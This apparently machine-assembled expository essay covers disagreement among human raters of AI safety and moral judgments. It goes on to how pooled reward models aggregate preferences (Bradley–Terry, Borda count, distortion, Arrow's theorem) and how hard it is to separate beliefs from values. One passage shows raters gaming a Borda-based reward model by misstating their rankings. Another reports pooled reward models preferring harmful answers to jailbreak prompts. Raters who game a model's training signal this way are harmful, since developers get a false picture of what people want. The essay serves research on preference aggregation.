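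For each dataset, the table shows the ethnic or regional group whose members agreed with each other most, relative to how much they agreed with outsiders. The last row estimates how much two members of that group disagree, as a percentage of how much a member and an outsider disagree. The formula is (1 − agreement within the group) / (1 − agreement with outsiders). The result is approximate because the formula assumes that chance disagreement is the same in both comparisons.

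| | DICES | DIVE | D3CODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 350 conversations | 1,000 images | 4,554 comments |
| Raters | 104 | 637 | 4,309 |
| Ratings per item | 104 | About 32 | At least 24 |
| Most distinct group | Latino raters | Black raters | Sub-Saharan Africans |
| Agreement within the group | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Agreement with outsiders | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Disagreement remaining within the group | 97% | 96% | 96% |

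Even in these groups, then, people disagree with members of their own group nearly as much as with people outside it. Narrower groups are sometimes more distinct. In DIVE, Black raters aged 18 to 27 had an alpha of 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with everyone else. Rastogi and colleagues report this as a ratio of 1.38, which looks large partly because both alphas are small. Two raters in this group still disagreed about 88 percent as much as one of them and an outsider.

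Homan and colleagues studied the same question with a statistical model of 1,340 DICES conversations and 252 raters. A model given only the identities of the rater and the conversation explained about 58.8 percent of the variation in the answers. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4 percent. The small increase understates the role of demographics, because the first model's separate term for each rater already captured average differences between groups. The added factors alone explained about 28 percent, but they include the phase of data collection, and later raters saw more unsafe conversations. Adding demographics hardly changed the estimated spread between individual raters, so people with similar backgrounds still differed widely.

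Homan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that demographics play "a powerful role," especially in combination. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Both conclusions can be true because groups can differ in their average views even if demographics poorly predict what any one person will say. Those average differences matter when developers choose whom to ask.

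How much demographics matter also depends on the task. The 2025 reanalysis found that demographics predicted ratings of toxic comments much better than ratings of safety in DICES. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) studied harmful posts about American elections and found the strongest association between political ideology and calling a post speculation, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most associations were much weaker. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) compared several datasets and found that both culture and demographics generally helped predict safety ratings, even after accounting for individual raters and items. In D3CODE, however, demographics did not reduce the unexplained differences between raters, possibly because the dataset does not record ethnicity.

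The Moral Machine, the website about driverless cars, compared countries on a far larger scale, with about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in its 2018 report. Around the world, people tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The average choices in 130 countries formed three clusters: a Western one that included North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one that included Japan and Indonesia, and a Southern one made up largely of Latin American countries. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster. But visitors to the website were not representative of their countries, and clusters of national averages do not show how much people within a country disagree.

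### Carelessness, unclear items and real differences

Raters in the same group may disagree because their moral perceptions differ, as when one understands an image and sees nothing wrong with it. But they can also disagree because a rater clicked without reading or couldn't tell what the image showed.

Researchers identify careless raters by using attention checks and looking for unusual patterns of answers. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of their original 123 raters, including people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Davani and colleagues slipped five plainly harmless comments into each person's batch and removed anyone who called one of them offensive. This check catches people who click at random, but not people who choose "not offensive" every time. Rastogi and colleagues, who also used harmless images as checks, therefore flagged people who marked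 more than 35 images as not harmful. They reviewed those people's answers by hand, because a careful rater might see little harm in most of the images.

Treating disagreement itself as a sign of carelessness is riskier. Homan and colleagues used unusually frequent disagreement with other raters as one sign, though they excluded people only after inspecting their answers. Someone who was the only rater to recognize a coded insult would look unreliable by this measure. Strict filtering can make raters seem to agree more by removing the people who see something different.

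Researchers let raters say when they are unsure, which helps identify unclear items. DIVE's raters could explain that an image made no sense to them or that they lacked the cultural background to judge it. In D3CODE, people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they did not understand about 6 percent of the comments, compared with about 2 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese-influenced region. This is surprising because the comments were in English. People in some places may be more willing to admit confusion, while others guess, and guesses can't be distinguished from opinions in the data.

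An item can also be unclear even when no one is confused by it. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human answers, includes a DICES conversation in which the chatbot says, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." One reader may find this considerate and another manipulative. If so, they disagree about what the chatbot meant, and more context might settle it.

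The best sign of a real difference is a pattern that carelessness and confusion would not produce. Prabhakaran and colleagues test for patterns between groups by repeatedly shuffling the raters' demographic labels at random and recalculating agreement each time. If agreement within the real group is higher than in nearly all the shuffled ones, it is probably not due to chance. The test cannot detect differences that follow no recorded group, such as two sisters of similar age disagreeing about religious jokes. It can also pick up differences in how groups understand the language or use the scale.

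A more direct way to separate noise from lasting differences is to ask the same people twice. Suppose the answers are yes or no, and each person has a settled view of every item but sometimes gives the wrong answer by accident. If people contradict themselves on 18 percent of items, and two different people disagree on 36 percent, then:

share of items with different settled views = (0.36 − 0.18) / (1 − 2 × 0.18) = 0.28

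In this example, the two people would disagree on about a quarter of the items even if neither ever made a mistake. The published agreement figures for DICES, DIVE and D3CODE compare different people rather than the same person on two occasions, so they don't show how much of the disagreement is noise. Asking the same person twice also can't rule out unclear items as a cause of disagreement, because someone may misread a comment the same way both times. To test for that, researchers would have to clarify the item and see whether people still disagreed.

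### Telling disputed cases from agreed ones

Some tests of AI have left disputed cases out. *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents the ETHICS benchmark, a collection of more than 130,000 examples of everyday moral judgments. Several people relabeled each example, and the researchers discarded examples with low agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. A high score on the benchmark shows that a model can predict judgments few of the raters disputed, which is useful, but it gives little evidence of how the model handles disagreement.

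Models can also learn to predict where people will disagree. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama to predict directly whether four people would disagree about which values, such as achievement or personal security, lay behind a short argument. It scored 0.80 on F1, which is high only when a model finds most of the disputed cases and raises few false alarms. Random guessing scored 0.51, and models that first predicted each person's labels and then compared them scored at most 0.36. It may be easier to predict that people will disagree than to predict who will say what. But identifying the values behind an argument is different from judging whether an act is wrong, so models may not do as well at predicting which moral judgments people will dispute.

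### Whether models reproduce the spread of judgment

A model can match the majority's verdict on every case and still give a false impression of how many people share it. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. One person, for example, could afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school but had two children to support. The researchers had an AI model rewrite the posts so the tested models would be less likely to recognize them from training. They then asked each model for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given.

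If 60 percent of people find an act acceptable and a model calls it acceptable 90 percent of the time, the gap is 0.30. The best individual models had an average gap of 0.25. Combining the answers of several models reduced it to 0.22. Models came close to the human figures when people largely agreed, but the average gap for OpenAI's models rose to about 0.34 when people were almost evenly divided. On a dilemma that split people 50-50, a gap of that size means the model gave one answer about 84 percent of the time.

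We should expect some increase from any model that favors one answer. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would have a gap of 0.05 when people split 95 to 5, and 0.50 when they split evenly. The models in the study did better than that on divided cases, but they still made the dilemmas look much less disputed than they were. They included GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini, which newer models have since replaced, so the size of the gap may be different now.

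Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons behind the verdicts, using software and human reviewers to sort them into 60 values. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of all the values they mentioned, while people's top ten made up 35.2 percent. Nine values appeared on both lists. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. The models mostly gave reasons that people also give, but they relied far more on the most common ones.

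Part of this contrast may come from comparing a few models with a large number of people, since any one person also tends to repeat favorite reasons. The difference was smaller within individual dilemmas. On a scale where 0 means everyone cites the same value and 1 means all values are equally common, people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. When the researchers prompted the models with values that people often cite on the topic, the models' verdicts moved closer to the distribution of human verdicts and their reasons became more varied.

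In this study, telling models to answer as people of particular ages and genders was less effective, and did no better than the best models without such instructions. That is unsurprising if most disagreement is between people with similar backgrounds, as it is in the safety datasets.

Rastogi and colleagues appear to have found the opposite with DIVE. They asked a small version of Google's Gemma to rate the images, and its ratings had a correlation of only 0.02 with people's. The correlation rose to 0.23 when the prompt described the rater's gender, age group and ethnicity. But that prompt also explained that 4 meant very unsafe, while the first asked for a score from 0 to 4 without saying which end meant harmful. The improvement may therefore have come from explaining the scale, so the experiment does not show whether the model used the raters' backgrounds.

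## What one value function learns from people who disagree

Datasets that keep every rater's answer are still the exception. To train a language model, developers usually combine the comparisons from all their raters and fit one reward model to them. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts every rater's choices from the difference between two answers' scores, which the logistic function, σ, turns into a probability:

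P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The formula suits one person whose judgment is slightly unreliable. When she compares two answers, she perceives each one's value as its score plus a random error, and picks the one that seems better. The closer the scores are, the more often she picks the answer with the lower score. Developers who fit this formula to many people's choices treat them all as one such person. If a believer dislikes a joke about the Bible and an atheist enjoys it, the formula treats their disagreement as random error. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the person described by the fitted scores a "mythical user."

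### Weak majorities and strong minorities

Suppose 60 percent of raters mildly favor answer A, which is worth 1 to them, while B is worth nothing. The other 40 percent see a serious harm in A and strongly favor B, which is worth 10 to them, while A is worth nothing. Each rater always picks the answer they favor, so A wins 60 percent of the comparisons. The best-fitting scores are the ones that predict this:

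r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The average utilities are:

A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

B: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

The reward model ranks A first, although B is worth more than six times as much on average. The comparisons and scores would be the same if B were worth 1,000 to the minority, or if all the raters were nearly indifferent and each picked A 60 percent of the time. The pooled ranking is wrong here whenever the minority cares more than 1.5 times as much as the majority.

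*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. Its answers become slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the grant to afford college.

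Real raters are less consistent than those in the 60/40 example, and their inconsistency gives some information about how much they care. Suppose each rater's choices follow their own Bradley–Terry model. The majority, whose preference for A is mild, then picks A only 73 percent of the time, while the minority almost never picks it. A wins 44 percent of the comparisons overall, and the fitted scores correctly put B ahead by about 0.25.

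This correction is limited, because someone who already picks B every time can't pick it more often. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70 percent of people mildly prefer one option and 30 percent strongly prefer the other. The first option wins 51 percent of the comparisons however much the minority cares. The paper also shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the fitted scores reflect a weighted average of the raters' values, with less weight on raters whose choices are more predictable.

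A better analysis of the same comparisons would not remove the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always use pooled comparisons to rank answers correctly by average utility, even with unlimited data. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) showed in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that any method's estimate of the average utilities can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, even with only two raters and two answers.

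### The Borda count

With more than two answers, the result also depends on which answers developers ask raters to compare. Siththaranjan and colleagues study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects the raters' feedback but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as who the rater is. They proved that when developers pool comparisons with hidden context, the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda count. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a similar voting rule in the eighteenth century. An option's Borda count is its average win rate:

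Borda(a) = average of P(a preferred to b) over the options b

Fitting adjusts the scores until each option's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the option that wins more often must end up with the higher score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found this relationship between scores and win rates in 1929 while studying tournaments, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). The theorem assumes plenty of data and a separate score for every option, whereas a real reward model has to generalize from a small sample of comparisons.

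*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the Borda count with five people's favorite colors. The same pattern could arise when someone asks a chatbot for a joke about the Bible. The chatbot can tell an irreverent joke, tell a mild one or refuse. Three of five raters rank the irreverent joke first, the mild one second and the refusal last. The other two rank the mild joke first, the refusal second and the irreverent joke last.

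If all five raters compare every pair once, the mild joke wins seven comparisons, the irreverent joke six and the refusal two. The reward model therefore ranks the mild joke first, although three of the five raters prefer the irreverent one. Without the refusal, the irreverent joke would win three to two.

How often each comparison appears also matters. Suppose developers draw both answers in each pair at random from a pool that contains the two jokes in equal numbers. The table shows the Borda counts for different shares of refusals in the pool. A comparison of an answer with itself counts as a tie.

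| Refusals in the pool | Mild joke | Irreverent joke | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.5% | 55.5% | 23.0% |
| 33% | 63.3% | 56.7% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 57.5% | 35.0% |

The mild joke ranks first whenever refusals make up more than a fifth of the pool, even though no rater has changed their preferences. This happens because raters always prefer the mild joke to a refusal but don't always prefer the irreverent joke to one.

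Developers may change these shares by accident, since language models often produce many versions of the same answer. If the pool contains four versions of each joke and one refusal, the irreverent joke wins. Adding two slightly reworded refusals makes the mild joke win. Voting theorists call such near-duplicates clones, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that they badly affect the Borda count.

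Procaccia and colleagues demonstrated the effect with answers to the prompt "Describe Paris." A language model played three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original answers scored descriptions of romance highest. When the researchers added near-duplicate answers and retrained the reward model, it scored descriptions of art highest. They designed this example to show the problem, so it is not evidence of how often near-duplicates change the outcome in practice.

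The Borda count also has an advantage. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favors answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. In the example, nobody ranks the mild joke last, so someone who wants an AI to avoid giving offense might prefer it to the majority's choice. The usual criticism of the Borda count is that it rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason some models feel like "the safe average," even without explicit safety training.

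Raters who know how the system works can manipulate it, much as people could misstate their weights in Aliman and Kester's procedure. Suppose the three fans of the irreverent joke falsely claim to prefer a refusal to the mild joke. If all five raters again compare every pair once, the irreverent joke still wins six comparisons, but the refusal now wins five and the mild joke only four. The irreverent joke now comes first, as the three wanted.

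Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a different kind of hidden context. In a public dataset, some raters had chosen the more helpful of two answers, while others had chosen the less harmful one. The researchers trained one reward model on each group's choices and a third on both. They then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each jailbreak was paired with one safe answer and one harmful answer.

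| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model judged helpfulness nearly as well as the first model, but it preferred the harmful answer on a quarter of the jailbreaks. Each group of raters had followed its own instructions, and pooling their choices combined the two goals in a compromise that nobody had explicitly chosen.

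### How far the outcome can fall short

Gölz and colleagues measure the cost of pooling with a ratio called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of what the method chooses

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people get half of what they could have had. The distortion of a method is its ratio in the worst possible case. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model:

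P(person *i* prefers A to B) = σ(β × (u(*i*, A) − u(*i*, B)))

Here u(*i*, A) is what answer A is worth to person *i*, and β measures how closely choices follow utilities. If β is 4.6, a person choosing between an answer worth 1 and an answer worth 0 picks the worse one about 1 percent of the time.

They proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

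(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For a β of 4.6, this is about 2.34. To see why, suppose 19 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 81 percent value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks the special answer, and the majority picks against it somewhat more often than not. These tendencies cancel out, so every pair of answers splits people 50-50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.19, compared with 0.08 for the others, but nobody could tell from the comparisons which answer it is.

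Reward models have a weaker guarantee. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, training on the fitted scores leads to the answer with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues showed that the distortion of this method is at most the square of the limit above, and at least about β when β is large. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) later proved that it is at most twice the limit when people rank all the options, so that every pair counts equally. This bound is tighter than the squared limit when β is above about 3.8.

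| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 | Limit for any method | Gölz and colleagues' bound for Borda | Alipour and Goyal's bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.00 | 10.00 |

Distortion grows as people choose more consistently, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they feel. At a β of 4.6, the later bound guarantees at least 21 percent of the best possible average utility.

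In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which can make the worst case much worse. Suppose β is 10. Nearly everyone values answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but one person in 5,000 values only B. Developers compare A and B almost exclusively with C. B beats C slightly more often than A does, because a few people want B, so B gets a higher score than A. If the starting model hardly ever produces C and the penalty keeps it that way, training favors B, although A is worth 500 times as much on average. Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β in such cases. If developers also choose the two answers in a pair together instead of drawing each one independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

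These cases are contrived. The exponential result holds only when raters compare answers that differ greatly from those the starting model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when developers take the compared answers from the starting model itself.

Two experiments suggest that typical losses are smaller. Aouad and colleagues used language models to simulate people based on real survey participants, and found that standard training disagreed with the average preference on 12 percent of comparisons. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to test Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains on win rates without a reward model and achieves the best possible guarantee. When everyone got the same mix of coffees, the worst-served group had an average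 distortion of 1.28, so its members got roughly 78 percent of what the best single mix for them would have provided. People seldom feel as strongly about coffee as about abortion, so losses could be larger when they disagree about harm.

Average utility is a disputable standard. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose the best compromise between three equally large groups. One proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for the first group and $101 for each of the others, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum (203 to 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201). When one option had the larger sum and the other had the larger product, participants strongly preferred the one with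 the larger product. Multiplying the benefits gives more weight to whoever gets least.

Multiplying utilities instead of adding them would not fix the pooled ranking in the 60/40 example. If we add 1 to every utility to avoid multiplying by zero, B still beats A, by 11^0.4 ≈ 2.6 to 2^0.6 ≈ 1.5.

### Arrow's conditions

Replacing the Borda count with another voting rule would solve some of these problems and create others. Arrow's theorem says that no method of turning people's rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

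- It works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the overall ranking puts A above B.
- The order of A and B depends only on how people rank A against B.
- No single person always gets their way.

The third condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, matters most for reward models. The Borda count meets the other three but violates this one, as when the refusals determined which joke came first. Candidates in an election are usually fixed before anyone votes, but developers choose which answers raters see, so they can influence the ranking of two answers by adding a third, even unintentionally.

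An AI that could compare the strength of different people's preferences might escape the theorem, as Eckersley suggested, but pairwise comparisons leave out most of that information.

In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) take the theorem to mean that developers have to choose which conditions to give up, and point out that the formula developers use to fit the scores determines which ones they give up. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the raters' answers on each pair with the majority's answer before fitting the scores. This changes the voting rule, even though it looks like data cleaning. Answers are now ranked by how many others they beat in a majority vote, which is the Copeland rule. With the five raters above, the irreverent joke beats both alternatives by three to two, so it would now come first.

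Majority votes don't always produce a ranking. Suppose one rater prefers A to B to C, a second prefers B to C to A, and a third prefers C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent all three results, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

Reward models can even break the second condition, unanimity, although the Borda count itself meets it, because they can't give every answer an independent score. For example, if a model can score answers only by length and raters prefer the longer answer in most pairs, it learns to favor length. It will then score the longer answer higher even in a pair where everyone prefers the shorter one. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that such failures can happen with reward models that add up weighted features of an answer,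 and Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the result to more flexible models. The proofs don't show that these failures are common.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) also applies Amartya Sen's theorem about personal rights. Sen showed that no method of combining people's preferences can always respect unanimous preferences and also let at least two people each decide some private matter. Suppose a chatbot can show an irreverent joke to a believer, to an atheist or to nobody. The believer most wants nobody to see it, but would rather read it himself than let the atheist enjoy it. The atheist most wants the believer to read it, but would rather read it herself than have nobody see it.

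If the believer and the atheist each control what they read, showing the joke to nobody ranks above showing it to the believer, and showing it to the atheist ranks above showing it to nobody. But both prefer showing it to the believer over showing it to the atheist, so every option ranks below another. This conflict arises only because each cares about what the other reads. Many people have such preferences about AI, since they want it to refuse certain requests from anyone.

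### When a single function is enough

One value function works well when people nearly agree. An answer that every rater likes best gets the highest Borda count whatever the mix of comparisons, because it does better against each alternative than any other answer does. For methods such as Nash learning, which train on win rates, Brodkey and colleagues proved that distortion approaches 1 as the share of people with the same favorite answer approaches 100%, provided the AI is allowed to give that answer. Most people want a chatbot to answer a factual question correctly, so using a single score for accuracy is hardly unfair to anyone.

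A single function also works when disagreement is noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. These conditions would roughly hold if raters had similar values but were sometimes tired or distracted, since their errors would not favor any particular answer.

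The 60/40 example does not meet this condition. Individual values for A differ from the average by at most 0.6, while those for B differ by 4 or 6. Disagreement about harm is likely to fail it too, because a joke about the Bible divides people much more than a joke about the weather.

Real differences in values are less of a problem when both sides feel equally strongly. If B were worth only 1 to the minority in the example, the majority's choice would also have the higher average utility, 0.6 against 0.4. Aouad and colleagues proved this more generally: if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority prefers whichever of two answers has the higher average utility. But with more than two answers, standard training can still get the order wrong, because it ranks them by average win rate and not by the majority's choice on each pair.

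Developers can't tell from pooled comparisons alone which of these situations they are in. They would need further evidence, such as the same raters' answers when asked the same questions again.

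## Telling different perceptions from different values

Asking the same raters the same question twice can show that they really disagree, but not why. One rater may condemn an act less than another because she believes it does the victim less damage or because she cares less about that victim, and a rating of "harmful" doesn't separate these reasons.

Suppose a chatbot gives a recipe that involves boiling a lobster alive, and two raters judge how wrong this is on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple model of their answers is:

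condemnation = weight × perceived vulnerability

Perceived vulnerability is how much a rater believes the lobster can suffer, and the weight is how much that suffering matters to the rater. The first rater answers 0.8 and the second answers 0.2. The table lists three explanations for the second rater's answer and, for each one, what that rater would answer after becoming convinced that the lobster's vulnerability is 0.8.

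| | Weight | Perceived vulnerability | Answer now | Answer once convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second rater, if only beliefs differ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Second rater, if beliefs and values differ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second rater, if only values differ | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the raters differ only in their beliefs, the second rater moves to 0.8 and the disagreement disappears. If they differ only in how much they care, the second rater stays at 0.2. If they differ in both, the gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.4, so different beliefs accounted for a third of the original gap.

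The original answers don't favor one explanation over another. A question about a different victim might help. Both raters might think a dog is fully vulnerable. In that case, the second rater would rate boiling a dog at 1 if the two differ only in their beliefs about lobsters, and at 0.25 if the second cares less about suffering in general. But people may care about dogs and not about lobsters, in which case we can't use their answer about dogs to explain their answer about lobsters.

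Collecting more choices of the same kind does not help separate perception from values. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves this for a model in which raters' choices between two answers depend on the difference in value between them, multiplied by how much attention raters give to that difference. Raters pick the better answer 55 percent of the time when the difference is 0.2 and attention is 1, and also when the difference is 0.8 and attention is 0.25. More choices only make the estimate of the product more precise. A nearly even split can therefore mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one has a serious fault that few raters notice.

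Some ratings may express neither a belief nor a value. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters' answers often don't reflect a real preference, and that developers should check for this before deciding how to combine the answers. Someone who has never thought about lobsters may answer 0.2 only because the form requires a number.

### Why behavior alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which contains the person's values, and a planner, which turns those values into behavior. The planner includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. They proved that for any reward function, some planner produces exactly the behavior the person shows. Even complete data on what the person would do in every situation would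 therefore not be enough, on its own, for an AI to identify the person's values.

A man orders lobster every Friday. He may want lobster and choose rationally. He may hate lobster and always choose what he wants least. Or he may want nothing and order lobster by reflex. All three explanations predict his orders perfectly, so watching him for longer will not rule any of them out.

Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can express it. The absurd explanations do well because they need little more than a description of the man's behavior. A realistic explanation also has to specify which of his choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. Every realistic explanation also has an about equally simple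 counterpart, with opposite values and a planner that works against them.

The claim that realistic explanations are longer rests on informal arguments, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. But the mirror-image explanation alone is enough to prevent an AI from using simplicity to determine whether the man likes lobster or hates it.

People constantly judge each other's values, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share what they call normative assumptions, which concern what someone is likely to value and what counts as reasonable behavior. The lobster formula makes two such assumptions: that people condemn an act more when they believe the victim suffers more, and that they use the rating scale as intended. Without these assumptions, a rater who moved from 0.2 to 0.8 might enjoy the thought of suffering and be using the scale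 backward.

Economists face the same difficulty when they infer people's preferences from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and computer science, and explains that choices alone do not determine both preferences and beliefs. For a problem with two situations and two possible actions, its formula gives 11 unknown quantities, most of them about what the person expects to happen next, but the person's behavior provides only two quantities from which to estimate them. An incorrect account of someone's preferences can therefore fit every observed choice and still predict the wrong behavior when circumstances change, as it would for the second rater.

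Researchers usually separate beliefs from preferences by assuming one in order to estimate the other. If they assume that people's beliefs are accurate, they can infer preferences from choices. In professional tennis, researchers have done the reverse. They assumed that servers want to win, and used where the servers aimed to estimate what they believed about their chances. This method doesn't work for moral disagreements when both the beliefs and the values are in dispute.

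Observing someone in different circumstances can help distinguish their perceptions from their values. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments reveals their reward function up to a constant. But the proof assumes a particular model of how people choose, and Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains when nobody knows how the person reasons.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and compares two short clips of its movements. In one, the robot takes a step to the left, toward a dead end. In the other, it takes two steps toward the treasure. Someone who wrongly believes that the left edge of the map connects to the right edge will prefer the first clip, because they think it is a shortcut. An AI that assumes the person understands the map will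 conclude that the person values being on the left.

Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by the rewards during the clip plus the person's own estimate of what will follow. Two clips that end in the same place share that estimate, so a choice between them depends only on the rewards. They proved that, under two assumptions, this method recovers what the person wants even if their beliefs are false. One assumption is that the person expects the events in any clip to affect the future only temporarily. This assumption is reasonable for a robot looking for treasure, but not for a moral judgment about a death or another permanent harm.

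*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that no model of human reasoning will be completely accurate. It therefore matters how much error a method can tolerate. The paper cites experiments in which a wrong model of behavior led to large errors in inferring a person's values, and a more accurate model reduced them. People also change while an AI observes them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning to act well. It proves guarantees for some methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

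### Asking more than one question

Developers can ask raters questions as well as observe their behavior. The most direct approach is to ask about the belief and the verdict separately. If the second rater puts a lobster's vulnerability at 0.2, the formula gives a weight of 1, whereas an answer of 0.8 gives a weight of 0.25.

However, knowing someone's beliefs is not always enough to work out their values. A rater who is certain that lobsters feel nothing will answer 0 no matter how much weight they give to lobsters' suffering. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) states the general condition for success, which is that the model of the person's beliefs must be "complete". A model is complete if any difference in values that would not affect the person's feedback would also not affect how good the actual outcomes are. The model of the certain rater fails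 this test because the weight never affects the rater's feedback but matters a great deal if lobsters do suffer.

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the rater to suppose that lobsters feel pain and then say how wrong the recipe would be. This is easy to do, but people do not always accept a supposition. In the studies of moral dumbfounding, many participants kept believing that incest was harmful after the researchers told them it was not.

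A stronger test is to give raters real information about lobsters and ask again. A rater might still answer 0.2 for at least three reasons: not caring, not believing the information, or sticking to the first answer. Researchers can check for disbelief by asking about vulnerability again. Sticking to an answer is harder to deal with. *Moral judgements of fairness-related actions are flexibly updated* lists several effects that could distort judgments when information arrives after an initial decision. People tend to keep their current decision, like an option more once they have chosen it, pay less attention to information that conflicts with a first impression, and adjust too little from a starting point. Researchers could avoid these effects by giving another group the same information before its first rating.

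Raters can also explain their reasons. "Lobsters can't feel anything" points to a belief, while "It's only a lobster" suggests that the speaker gives the lobster's pain little weight, although they may also mean that lobsters can't feel much. Reasons can show how values depend on one another. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people's values have a rational structure, so an AI can infer some of them from others. Someone who opposes boiling lobsters only because it hurts them should not object to a painless method. But people don't always know their own reasons, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change how people describe their values.

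How long a rater takes to answer also provides some evidence. Xing reanalyzed 31,854 choices by 25 people, who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time for a single choice gave a little information about the size of the difference, while the choice itself gave almost none. Response times could therefore help distinguish a close decision from a fault that raters overlook, but they would not show whether a slow rater was unsure about the facts or torn between values.

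### Experiments that changed beliefs

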